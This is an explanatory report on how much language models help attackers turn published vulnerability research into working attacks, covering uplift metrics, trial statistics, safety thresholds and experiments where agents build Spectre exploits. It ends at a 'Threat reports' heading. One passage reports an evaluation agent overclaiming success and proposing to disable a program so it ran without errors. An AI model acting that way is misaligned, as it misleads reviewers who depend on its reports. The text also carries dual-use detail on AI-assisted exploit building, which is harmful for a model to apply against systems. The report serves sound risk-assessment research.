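# How much AI systems help attackers use published security research

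## What lies between a published attack technique and a working tool?

Much of what specialists know about breaking into computers is public. Researchers publish software flaws so that others can fix them, companies that investigate break-ins publish their findings, and academics present new attack methods at conferences. Attackers read this work too. For most of the field's history, an attacker who wanted to use it had to understand it and do the remaining work, or know somebody who could. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and write code, can now do some of that work. How much this helps attackers depends on how much work is needed to turn the published research into an attack, and on which parts of that work are hard.

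### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or a protocol that lets someone do what the system should forbid. *Vulnerability*, a reference page by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, lists programming mistakes, configuration choices, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes. The consequences range from exposed private data to physical injury.

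In a hypothetical case, a small company makes a document server, a program that sends visitors files from one folder when they ask for them by name. Its programmers forgot to check that the requested name refers to a file in that folder, so a visitor who words the request in the right way can get files from elsewhere on the machine. This kind of flaw, called path traversal, is one of the simpler ones.

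Path traversal, which uses a file name that leads out of the permitted folder, is an attack technique. It applies to a class of flaws rather than to a particular product. A proof of concept (PoC) is code, or sometimes just a list of steps, that shows that one specific flaw is real. For path traversal, it could be a few lines that fetch a harmless file from outside the folder. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to gain something, such as the file where the server keeps its database password. Turning a PoC into an exploit takes little work for path traversal. It can take a great deal of work for flaws in how a program handles memory, because the PoC often only crashes the program.

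A flaw is a zero-day as long as the maintainers do not know about it or have not fixed it. After disclosure and a fix it becomes an N-day, which attackers can still use against any server whose owner has not installed the update. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists several rival meanings of "zero-day", so two people can agree that a flaw is one without noticing that they mean different things. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's annual review (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts only flaws that attackers used before a patch was public, and reports 90 for 2025. It adds that zero-day exploits were historically closely held by the best-resourced groups. N-days are more widely accessible, since anyone can read the fix and what others have written about it.

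An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, running code, reading the result and trying again. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) contrasts such agents with older hacking tools, which perform a fixed set of actions on a target that the operator picks. An agent chooses its own next step, and nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

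### What an attacker can read

The CVE entry, which records one flaw in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, is the least detailed of the public texts. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) requires an entry to name an affected product and the type of flaw, summarize the problem in prose and link to at least one public source, but it does not require code or steps. From an entry for the document server, a reader would learn the product, probably the affected versions, and that a remote visitor can read files outside the folder, but not which request does it. The rules also prohibit an entry from being the first public disclosure of a flaw, so there is always another public source to consult.

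That other page is often an advisory, the vendor's or project's own notice about the flaw and its fix. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains that some advisories and similar disclosures only warn of a general problem in a piece of software, while others come with a PoC. A typical advisory for the document server would give the version that fixes the flaw, a setting that blocks it in the meantime, and perhaps whether the visitor needs an account.

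A patch reveals more, because when the software is open source, anyone can compare the code before and after the fix. In the document server, they would see a new check on file names and could work out what the old version let through. They would still have to find out how a request from outside reaches that code, and under which settings. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, treat the public information about a web flaw as growing in layers: a description, then the patch, then the full source of the files that the patch touches.

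Sometimes a finished PoC is also public. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 470,921 PoC reports from 13 platforms, matched them against 234,982 CVE entries, and found PoCs for only 21.1 percent of the entries. For path traversal the share was 32.8 percent, among the highest of the common flaw types. The true figures must be somewhat higher, because the matching relied on CVE numbers and fewer than a fifth of the PoC reports included one.

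A research paper usually focuses on the technique. Its readers might learn why programmers keep making this mistake with file names, how to search for it automatically and how many of a few hundred tested products had it. The paper might list the document server in one line of a table or leave out its name. The missing specifics may be in the research artifact, the code and data that researchers release so that others can reproduce their results. With their 2018 study, *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, Mu, Cuevas and colleagues released material on 368 flaws: for each, a completed report, a corrected PoC and a packaged copy of the vulnerable system. Someone who starts from an artifact like that can skip a lot of work.

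In threat reports, security companies describe attackers' tools and methods. One such report, the Google review, has a passage on extortionists who broke into Oracle's E-Business Suite, a widely used business program, as early as August 9, 2025, weeks before a patch existed. The passage gives the product, the CVE numbers, the dates and the suspected gang, but no code. A report on the document server might describe a gang that had been collecting password files for months, and list the traces it left in the logs. An attacker who read it would learn that the flaw is worth the trouble of exploiting, which none of the other texts can establish.

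### From the text to the harm

An attacker who has read about the document server and wants passwords from the companies that run it must first understand the idea well enough to recognize success. Then they need a copy of the vulnerable version to practise on, because trial and error against a live target attracts attention. Rebuilding the old software is often what takes longest. Zhao and colleagues needed more than 600 hours to build working environments for 100 web flaws. Rebuilding also gets harder with time. *ARVO* (2024), a project that keeps open-source flaws in rebuildable form, starts from the observation that old builds stop working as the components they depend on change.

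Published descriptions of flaws also leave out details needed to reproduce them. Mu and colleagues measured the effect of these gaps by having five experienced analysts try to reproduce 368 flaws, all memory errors in Linux software. Using only the public sources and a list of common-sense defaults, the analysts reproduced 54.9 percent in about 1,600 hours. They then dropped the restrictions and spent another 2,000 hours on debugging, guesswork and searching, which raised the total to 95.9 percent.

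Almost no report explained how to install the software, but a competent person could usually guess. The analysts got stuck when there was no proof of concept (PoC), or when there was one without instructions. In 74 cases the obvious way of running the PoC failed, and in 68 of those the analysts found the answer in reports about similar flaws. So a fair part of the expertise was having access to many other reports and knowing which to consult, and one could expect a language model to have that kind of expertise.

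More recent reports are not much better. Dang and colleagues asked security specialists to reproduce 150 flaws from their proof-of-concept reports. The specialists reproduced 42 using the reports alone, and the total rose to 118 when they added outside knowledge and tools. Only 58 percent of the reports in the full collection contained the steps for triggering the flaw, and fewer than 1 percent described what success looks like. For the document server the gaps would be small, because the attacker has to find which function hands out files, and there cannot be many.

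How hard the code is to write depends on the kind of flaw. A script for the document server takes a few lines, and anyone who has the PoC practically has the exploit. With a memory flaw, an attacker who can crash the program still has to turn the crash into control over what the program does next, which on a modern system means getting past several layers of defence. *ExploitBench* (2026), a test for AI agents, divides this work into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code, and measures each one separately. *ExploitGym* (2026) gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw and scores only what it does next. To succeed, the agent must retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running unauthorised code.

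AI agents also get stuck between triggering a crash and building a working exploit. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tested them on flaws in the kernel, the core of an operating system, and asked them to produce a controlled effect that an attacker could build on. Without a PoC to start from, the best agent solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and 1 of 20 Windows tasks. Agents that failed typically triggered the crash but could not turn it into anything useful. *CyberBinGym* (2026) looked at 22 tasks in which at least one agent had exploited the flaw. On those tasks, Codex stopped at a crash twice, Claude 13 times and Kimi 17 times. These numbers are not overall success rates, because they cover only tasks that some agent could solve, but they show that agents that reach a crash can differ widely in how often they turn it into an exploit.

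A real target also differs from the practice copy. It may run another version, keep its passwords in another place or sit behind a filter that rejects odd file names. An exploit that works one time in five may crash the service and alert its owner the other four times. The attacker also has to find out which companies run the document server, and then use the stolen password without anyone noticing. The texts about the flaw contain almost nothing on these steps. Charrier and colleagues describe one way attackers handle part of this, which is to favour routers and security appliances, most of which cannot run the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers. Official statistics mostly begin at this stage. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws under active exploitation, and according to SecurityWeek it counts failed attempts on real systems but not scanning, PoCs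 or exploit research. The catalogue therefore does not cover someone who spends months on the earlier stages and gives up.

Attackers have traditionally needed scarce expertise to fill the gaps in poor reports, turn memory errors into dependable exploits, and stay hidden afterwards. Expertise has mattered much less for flaws like the one in the document server. Charrier and colleagues similarly say that injection flaws, which let an attacker smuggle commands into a program's input, often give reliable control without the complications of memory corruption. Attackers can also use other people's expertise. Happe and colleagues recall that Metasploit, a long-established collection of packaged exploits, made them available to people who could not have written them. Commercial surveillance companies sell finished attacks to governments and others, and in 2025 Google attributed more zero-days to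 these companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Attackers without skills therefore had options before language models, and any estimate of uplift, the improvement in success, speed or cost that AI brings, has to use those options as its baseline. Happe and colleagues hold that the skill needed has now "dropped sharply", but their paper is an ethical analysis and does not measure the drop.

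### Why defenders need the same texts

The owner of a document server has to go through several of the same stages, all of which require knowing roughly what the attack looks like. They read the advisory to check whether their version is affected. With a PoC they can test their own machine, which is more reliable than going by the version number, and they can run it again after the update to see whether the fix works. If they cannot update yet, they can write a detection rule that flags requests for files outside the folder, and search old logs for the traces listed in a threat report.

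Developers depend on such detail even more. Mu and colleagues describe a Facebook user who found a way to post on anyone's timeline. The company's engineers set the report aside because it lacked the details needed to reproduce the problem, and took it up after someone had used the flaw on the chief executive's page. In interviews for *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024), maintainers said that reproducing a flaw is critical to fixing it. One maintainer had found a flaw so hard to fix that the team removed the affected feature. Dang and colleagues list other uses for proofs of concept (PoCs), including weeding out false alarms from automated scanners and checking whether a flaw in one component affects the products built on it. A PoC can also become a permanent test that fails if a later change brings the flaw back.

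CERT/CC treats the question of how much to publish as a balance between giving defenders enough information to act and helping attackers as little as possible. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes later. Keeping quiet about a flaw also has risks. CERT/CC points out that attackers can find undisclosed flaws, although many flaws may never be attacked. Updates take effort, so people put them off unless they have a reason to install them. In CERT/CC's experience, far fewer people install a fix when the vendor does not mention the flaw behind it. If the makers of the document server added their new check in a routine release without mentioning the flaw, many owners would put off the update, while anyone who compared the two versions of the code could still find the check.

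## What is uplift, and how can it be measured?

Suppose two people with the same training read the advisory for the document server, and only one of them has a language model. Uplift is the difference the model makes to their chance of ending up with a working exploit:

Uplift = P(success with the text and AI) − P(success with the text and ordinary tools)

P stands for probability. Ordinary tools include search engines, manuals and existing attack software. If 10 percent of people succeed without the model and 45 percent succeed with it, the uplift is 35 percentage points. The definition of success should include a deadline, because many people would succeed in a year but not in a day.

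Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several usages. The research institute RAND has used the word for any improvement in human performance, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it for help given to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next, which need not involve a person.

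### Other ways to express it

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it, which is 4.5 in the example above. A ratio makes it easier to compare tasks with different scoring systems, but it hides the starting point. A rise from 0.1 to 1 percent and a rise from 10 to 100 percent are both tenfold. If people succeed only with AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked. In a small trial, though, the group without AI can easily score zero by chance.

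Success rates also don't measure the time AI saves an attacker who would have succeeded without it, but who now needs two days instead of ten. For an attacker who can keep trying, the average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. At $1,000 per attempt, raising the success rate from 10 to 45 percent cuts the average cost of a success from $10,000 to about $2,200.

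Another way to measure uplift is to count how many people become capable of an attack. If an AI system raises the chance of success from 0.1 percent to 1 percent for each of 100,000 people, the uplift per person is 0.9 percentage points, but the expected number of successes rises from 100 to 1,000.

### What the answer depends on

Measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. Someone with Metasploit and a good search engine has less to gain from a model than someone with neither. A baseline without AI is also getting harder to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines now have AI built in and that participants in the group without AI can use a chatbot at home. A bonus for good performance gives them a reason to do so. This leakage usually makes uplift look smaller than it is.

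Uplift also depends on the attacker's skill. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) measured a gain of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants on the easiest attack they tested, although most of their results were not statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even a modest gain could matter more when they combine it with specialists and advanced equipment.

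A task can be too easy or too hard to show any uplift. AI cannot raise the success rate if every participant can exploit the document server unaided, and the uplift is also zero if nobody can exploit a hardened operating system even with AI. Results from one kind of task may not carry over to another. A review table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a study in which 57 novices were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks when they had AI. That result does not show whether they could have done the laboratory work.

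Finally, a model that refuses some requests will give less help than the same model with its safeguards off, so it is useful to measure uplift both ways. Results with safeguards on describe what an ordinary customer gets, while results with them off are closer to what an attacker gets after bypassing the safeguards or downloading an open-weight model that has few of them.

### The publication effect

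To find uplift, one keeps the text the same and changes the tools. To find the publication effect, one keeps the tools the same and asks what difference it makes to publish the text:

Publication effect = P(success if the text is public) − P(success if it is not)

Combining the two gives a two-by-two comparison, with the text published or not and AI available or not. The figures below are invented, and AI has two rows because the result depends on the strength of the model.

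| Tools | Text unpublished | Text published | Publication effect | Uplift with the text published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 10% | 8 points | – |
| Moderate model | 5% | 45% | 40 points | 35 points |
| Strong model | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 40 points |

The moderate model cannot come up with the attack technique, but it can do most of the programming once a paper explains the idea. The model alone adds 3 percentage points to attackers' baseline success rate of 2 percent, and the paper alone adds 8. Together they add 43 points, far more than the sum of 11. The strong model can work out most of the technique without the paper, so publishing adds only 10 points, even though attackers succeed most often with this model.

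Measured as a ratio, the effect of publishing is smaller with the strong model than without AI, although it is slightly larger in percentage points. Publishing multiplies the success rate by five without AI, by nine with the moderate model and by only 1.25 with the strong one. Percentage points are the better guide to harm because they show how many more attacks succeed. If 1,000 people try, publishing leads to 80 more successes without AI, 400 more with the moderate model and 100 more with the strong one.

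The unpublished column is hard to fill in with real data, because a model's training data may have covered a well-known technique even if the paper is left out of the prompt. Experimenters need flaws that became public after the model's training ended, or ones that nobody has published. The table also leaves out the benefit to defenders, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to publish.

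### Capability, uplift and harm

Uplift is what a person gains from using a model. It is easily confused with what the model can do alone, and both are easily confused with the rise in real harm. Benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do alone. For example, the cyber ranges in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* are simulated networks in which a model tries to carry out a complete attack on its own. Such tests are quick to repeat and treat every model the same way. They show what a model can do under certain conditions, but they cannot establish uplift without a human comparison group.

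Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone and people with AI. If the success rates were 10, 60 and 40 percent respectively, the model would have raised people's success rate by 30 points but would have done better without them. A trial without the AI-only group would measure the 30-point gain but not the more worrying 60 percent success rate. Something similar may explain why Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reached a more alarming conclusion about agents than RAND did in its earlier trial of people with chatbots. However, the agents were also newer, so we can't be certain that the human role explains the whole difference.

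Randomised trials are the best evidence on what people gain from AI, because chance decides who gets it and the groups should otherwise be alike. But each trial tests only particular people using a particular model on a particular task. Volunteers also work on safe substitutes for real attacks, with no victim who might notice them. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of such studies. One recurring problem is that the models, and people's skill in using them, change faster than researchers can run the trials.

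Incident data comes closest to measuring actual harm. Resilience, a cyber insurer, reported that in its claims from the first half of 2026, AI was adding to losses by making phishing and similar deception more effective, but that new, AI-native attacks had not yet become a separate cause of insured loss. These claims come only from Resilience's customers, and the company sells protection against such losses. Incident records in general leave out undetected attacks and rarely show how an attack would have gone without AI.

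They are also of little use for disasters that have never happened. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as one that blacks out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Estimates for such cases rely mainly on expert judgement, which can cover future models and secretive attackers but is hard to check.

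### Why small trials miss large effects

Even if AI made no difference, two groups of people would rarely have exactly the same success rate. The standard error (SE) describes how much the difference between them tends to vary by chance. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂, and the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, then:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds about two standard errors. Suppose AI more than doubles the success rate, from 10 to 25 percent, and a trial has 40 people in each group. The standard error is 8.3 points, so the observed difference must exceed 16 points to be significant. The true difference is 15 points, so more than half of such trials would not produce a significant result.

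A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. In this example, researchers would need about 100 people per group for 80 percent power and about 160 for 95 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95 percent, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Some of the trials they list had 8 or 10 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts more weight on avoiding false alarms and sets a significance level of 0.005 for new claims instead of the usual 0.05. Meeting both recommendations would take about 245 people per group.

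Uplift is even harder to detect when successes are rare. Detecting a fivefold rise from 10 to 50 percent with 95 percent power at the usual significance level takes roughly 30 people per group, while detecting one from 2 to 10 percent takes about 225. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Four of those with AI (5.2 percent) completed the series, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6 percent). The formula gives a rough 95 percent range from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would almost double the success rate. So the trial rules out a very large gain in completions, but not a moderate one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how much uplift would matter and then testing whether the data can exclude it.

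*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) holds that no study size is objectively optimal, and it uses a rule of thumb instead of statistical power to choose one. The rule starts from the probability that an attacker would stop using AI after a failed attempt. If that probability is one in ten, the group with AI should have about ten people. Watching ten people closely may well show where they get stuck and what kind of help they ask for, but ten people are too few to distinguish an uplift of 5 points from one of 25.

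### Estimating the damage in dollars

Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried to estimate annual damage from benchmark scores in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025). They modelled nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to top-level state espionage, with data theft, ransomware and infrastructure sabotage in between. For each scenario, they calculated expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. For ransomware against small companies, they estimated that, without AI, 10 groups would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4 percent chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success, or roughly $102 million a year in total.

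The attacker has to complete every necessary step, such as breaking in, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. Experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them.

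Nine human experts did this for the small-company ransomware scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. For the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and their estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the humans'.

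With the best AI of October 2025, estimated risk rose in seven scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It fell in state espionage and in ransomware against large companies. At least part of the fall is probably an artefact, because Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes. It is also possible that AI tools mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which was the explanation the simulated experts gave.

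The simulated experts' estimates were very uncertain. For ransomware against small companies, the estimates with current AI ranged from about $9 million a year at the 5th percentile to about $1.7 billion at the 95th, a factor of roughly 200. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can get around all safeguards and that defenders do not adapt. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

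One commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of its project, doubted that multiplying many narrow estimates was better than asking experts for the total. The commenter pointed out that the factors are not independent, since profitable attacks attract more attackers and heavy losses make defenders spend more. The team accepted this, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. They had not yet compared the two approaches or checked their models against real incidents, so for now the model is more useful for locating disagreements than for predicting losses.

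### Thresholds without numbers

AI developers' safety frameworks, their policies for managing severe risks, often call for stronger safeguards once a model gives attackers material uplift, meaning enough help to matter. One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical threats is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic has asked whether a model could "significantly help" someone deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and Google has promised to track assistance with "high impact cyber attacks". OpenAI's baseline is unusually clear, but its threshold does not specify how much assistance is meaningful.

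In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies, all of which got less than 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe", with no measurable condition. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has crossed its own threshold, and easy for the company to shift it. The vagueness may also matter legally, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. Stelling and colleagues wrote their assessment at SaferAI, which advocates quantitative risk modelling, so their harsh marks for vague thresholds are unsurprising.

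A company could easily set a numeric limit on uplift, but checking whether a model had reached it would be expensive. If the limit were 5 percentage points of uplift over a 10 percent baseline, a trial would need nearly 700 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a model that had just reached it. The company could instead set a limit high enough for an affordable trial to detect, and accept that the trial might miss smaller gains. Either way, it would have to state the baseline, the attacker's skill, the task and whether the safeguards were on, because the same model can fall below the limit or exceed it depending on each of them.

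## Can language models build working attacks from research papers and threat reports?

Most experiments on AI and published security research start from catalogued software flaws. *ReproBench* (2026), for example, collected 450 runs in which five models tried to reproduce 30 flaws from their CVE numbers. Catalogued flaws are convenient because the product and version are known and success is usually easy to test. A research paper on an attack technique may have no target until somebody picks one, and a threat report describes a whole intrusion, in which the software flaw can be a small part. Far fewer researchers have tested what models can build from research papers or threat reports. The most direct test for research papers covers only two attacks, both on processors.

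### Two attacks on processors

A processor saves time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. If a guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. Spectre, disclosed in 2018, uses those traces to read data that a program should keep secret. Prime+Probe, an older attack, infers what another program is doing from tiny differences in how fast the memory responds. Public code exists for most well-known attacks of this kind, but each version fits one chip and one victim program. To adapt the code to another chip, an expert has to retune and sometimes restructure it.

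*uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do that work, using GPT-4o (released in May 2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder (July 2025). The models received a description of the task, including the victim program, but not the original papers. Those papers were probably in their training data, since both attacks had been public for years.

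In the main comparison, Qwen3-Coder tried to build a working attack using the first variant of Spectre on an ARM processor, with ten runs per set-up. A run succeeded if the finished program recovered at least half the bytes of a secret specified in the task. A single agent that could run its code and take measurements on the chip never succeeded. With added notes on the attack, it succeeded in 5 of 10 runs. The full system, which also divided the work among several agents, succeeded in 7. Without the specialised measuring tools, the full system succeeded in only 1. With so few runs, the difference between 5 and 7 could easily be chance, though the jump from 0 to 5 probably isn't.

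The system derived the notes from working attack code, not from the papers, and an expert corrected some of them. For Spectre, GPT-4o needed eight notes, five of them corrected by an expert. Qwen3-Coder needed six, one of them corrected, and Claude needed five, none of them corrected. The comparison is therefore closer to measuring the effect of publishing a research artifact than the effect of publishing a paper. The attack technique was public in every run. Qwen3-Coder scored its 0 percent about seven years after Spectre was disclosed, with whatever it had retained from the papers and articles published since.

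On an AMD processor without notes, GPT-4o produced a working Spectre program in 2 of 10 runs, Claude and Qwen3-Coder produced none, and no model got Prime+Probe to work. The full system raised the Spectre success rate on that processor to 90 percent for Claude, 70 percent for Qwen3-Coder and 60 percent for GPT-4o, the smallest gain of the three.

The highest success rate for Spectre was 100 percent, which Claude reached on the ARM processor. The highest for Prime+Probe was 80 percent, which Qwen3-Coder reached on the AMD and Intel processors and Claude reached on Intel. The bar for success on Prime+Probe was low, because the code only had to produce a measurable timing difference of at least five clock cycles and did not have to steal any data. The researchers also tested five altered victim programs that the standard Spectre code could not attack without changes. Success rates on these ranged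 from 40 to 80 percent, with five runs for each combination of model and program, which suggests that the models adapted the code to some extent and did not only copy it.

A Spectre program from Qwen3-Coder cost $1.25 on average and took 349 seconds (nearly six minutes), although the paper's abstract gives a time of under four minutes. If that average cost includes failed runs, each working program cost about $1.80. A program from Claude cost about $3. These figures exclude the cost of the reference code, the preparation of the notes and the expert's time. Others have already done much of that work for an attack with public code, but it would be the main expense for a new attack.

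Dipta and colleagues argue that their system helps defenders more than attackers, partly because its success rates suggest that attackers would still have a lot of work to do. The success rates are weak evidence for this, since anyone who fails can try again for a few dollars. The differences between the experiment and a real attack are better evidence. The task description included the victim program, and the researchers ran everything on their own machines. An attacker would have to find similar code in software that people use and get their own program running on the same machine as that software.

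### What the papers leave out

The failed programs often ran without errors and contained most of the right parts, but they leaked nothing. Some parts were missing, incomplete, or in the wrong place or order. Many such mistakes would cause a visible error in ordinary software, but this code can look correct and still fail because its effect depends on timing inside the chip, which the source code doesn't show. Values that suited one processor family were also far off on another.

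The single agent also misjudged its own failures. When its program leaked nothing, it often concluded that the chip was protected against the attack or that there was too much noise, and stopped too early. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) addresses the same weakness in another field by building validation checks into the agent's workspace instead of relying on instructions to be careful.

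Research papers leave out much of what a reader needs because their authors write for colleagues who already know most of it. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a classification of this unstated knowledge from the sociologist Harry Collins. Some of it concerns earlier work, where an author reuses a known component and assumes that readers have met it. Some is practical skill that people acquire by running the code and watching what happens. The hardest kind to recover is a research community's shared habits, which no single paper spells out and which people can learn only from many implementations.

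This fits the processor experiment fairly well. The measuring tools supplied the feedback that a practised person gets from running things, and the notes supplied common knowledge in the field that the model lacked. Removing either one cut the success rate to 10 percent or less. But the missing knowledge differed between models, and notes written for GPT-4o worked much worse for the other two, so what counts as unstated depends partly on the model.

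Li and colleagues also tried to recover this knowledge automatically. Their system read the code of related papers, ran its own attempts and collected practices that recurred in similar projects. On 40 test papers, its results came within about 10 percent of the official implementations on average. If the same holds for attack research, withholding one paper's code protects less once the code for related papers is public. But nobody has shown this for attacks, and code that performs 10 percent worse may be fine in many fields but useless for an attack as delicate as Spectre.

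Papers and reports sometimes omit details needed to reproduce the work. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the methods descriptions and data from 48 social-science papers, without the code or results. The agents could largely reproduce the published findings. The causes of their failures included the agents' mistakes and details missing from the papers. Similar omissions held up human analysts working from vulnerability reports.

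### What newer models can rebuild

The models in the processor experiment are well behind those of late 2026, so the experiment's 0 percent result may be out of date. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from other kinds of computer science. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took code that researchers had released with their papers and deleted the part containing each paper's main contribution. They gave an agent the rest and asked it to write a replacement that beat the original. The 48 tasks cover 13 areas, from databases to security and cryptography.

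Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58 percent of the tasks, every other agent passed fewer than half, and there were 16 tasks that no agent passed. A pass required beating the researchers' code on every measure and every hidden test, so an agent could build a usable replacement and still fail. In a task on looking up database entries without revealing which one is wanted, the model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced part of the published design with a method from disk storage and made every reply smaller. However, unlike someone who has only the paper, the agents started from a working codebase with a defined part missing and got a score for every attempt. The security tasks also include defences, such as a system that limits what AI agents may do, so the overall pass rate doesn't measure skill at building attacks.

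*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much released code matters. It groups 100 machine learning papers from one conference by what their authors had released. Four agents tried to reproduce one central result from each paper.

| What the authors had released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
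| No code | 15% |

The papers in the three groups differ in other ways, so the missing code may not explain the whole drop. Still, 58 of the 73 successful runs used the authors' own main program. A run cost about $12 on average, or $66 per confirmed success. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, and stronger agents might well do better.

Failed attempts used only 29 percent of their computing time allowance on average, so a shortage of time was rarely the problem. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. *RepLLM* (2025), which presents a system for rebuilding computer-networking research, also lists the lack of reliable verification among the main barriers.

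Outside computer science, even the newest models seldom fully reproduce a paper's results. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), the company UniPat AI tested ten agent set-ups, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on experiments from 93 papers in physics, chemistry, biology and robotics. The best set-up fully reproduced 13 of them, or 14 percent, although the highest average score for partial progress was 59 percent. The agents could often build the model and run the simulation, but then failed to show that the result supported the paper's claim. People also find this kind of work hard. Human experts scored 41 percent on PaperBench, an earlier test on machine learning papers, and the best agent scored 27 percent, according to figures cited in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026).

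It is unclear what these scores imply for attacks. A scientific reproduction has to follow the paper's method and match its numbers, while an attacker can change anything as long as the result works. Attacks are also often simple to test, for example by checking whether a secret was revealed. Both points suggest that reproduction benchmarks could understate what a model can do with an attack paper. But an attacker needs a faithful copy of the target for such a test to help, and would have to build the kind of environment that the benchmarks provide.

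### Running the code that security researchers release

If released code helps so much, it matters whether a model can get it running. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann et al., 2026) examined this for published security research, with the aim of helping the volunteers who check artifacts for conferences. It draws on an earlier study in which people spent more than eight person-years on 744 papers about machine learning in security. Only 298 of the papers had artifacts. The reviewers got 46 percent of the artifacts to run, and only 20 percent reproduced the published results.

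Heye and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, try to install and run the code for 311 papers. The agent succeeded with 23 (28 percent) of the 82 papers whose code the human reviewers had managed to run. It also reported success for 46 papers whose code had not run for the reviewers. Some of those successes may have been genuine, since the reviewers counted only code that ran when they followed the authors' instructions. But the agent's reports need checking, because during development it once proposed disabling an entire program so that it would run without errors.

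The team also combined the agent with a second small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which predicted from the text whether the code would run. The combination was right on 72 percent of 126 papers. Answering "no" every time would have scored slightly higher, because about 74 percent of these papers had code that did not run.

The models were weak even when the study came out, and some failures had ordinary causes, such as software that needed a graphical desktop or special hardware. Most importantly, the agent was running the papers' own code, and many of the papers may not have been about attacks. The study is useful here mainly as a reminder that a public artifact may not work for anyone, whether a person or an AI system.

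### Threat reports

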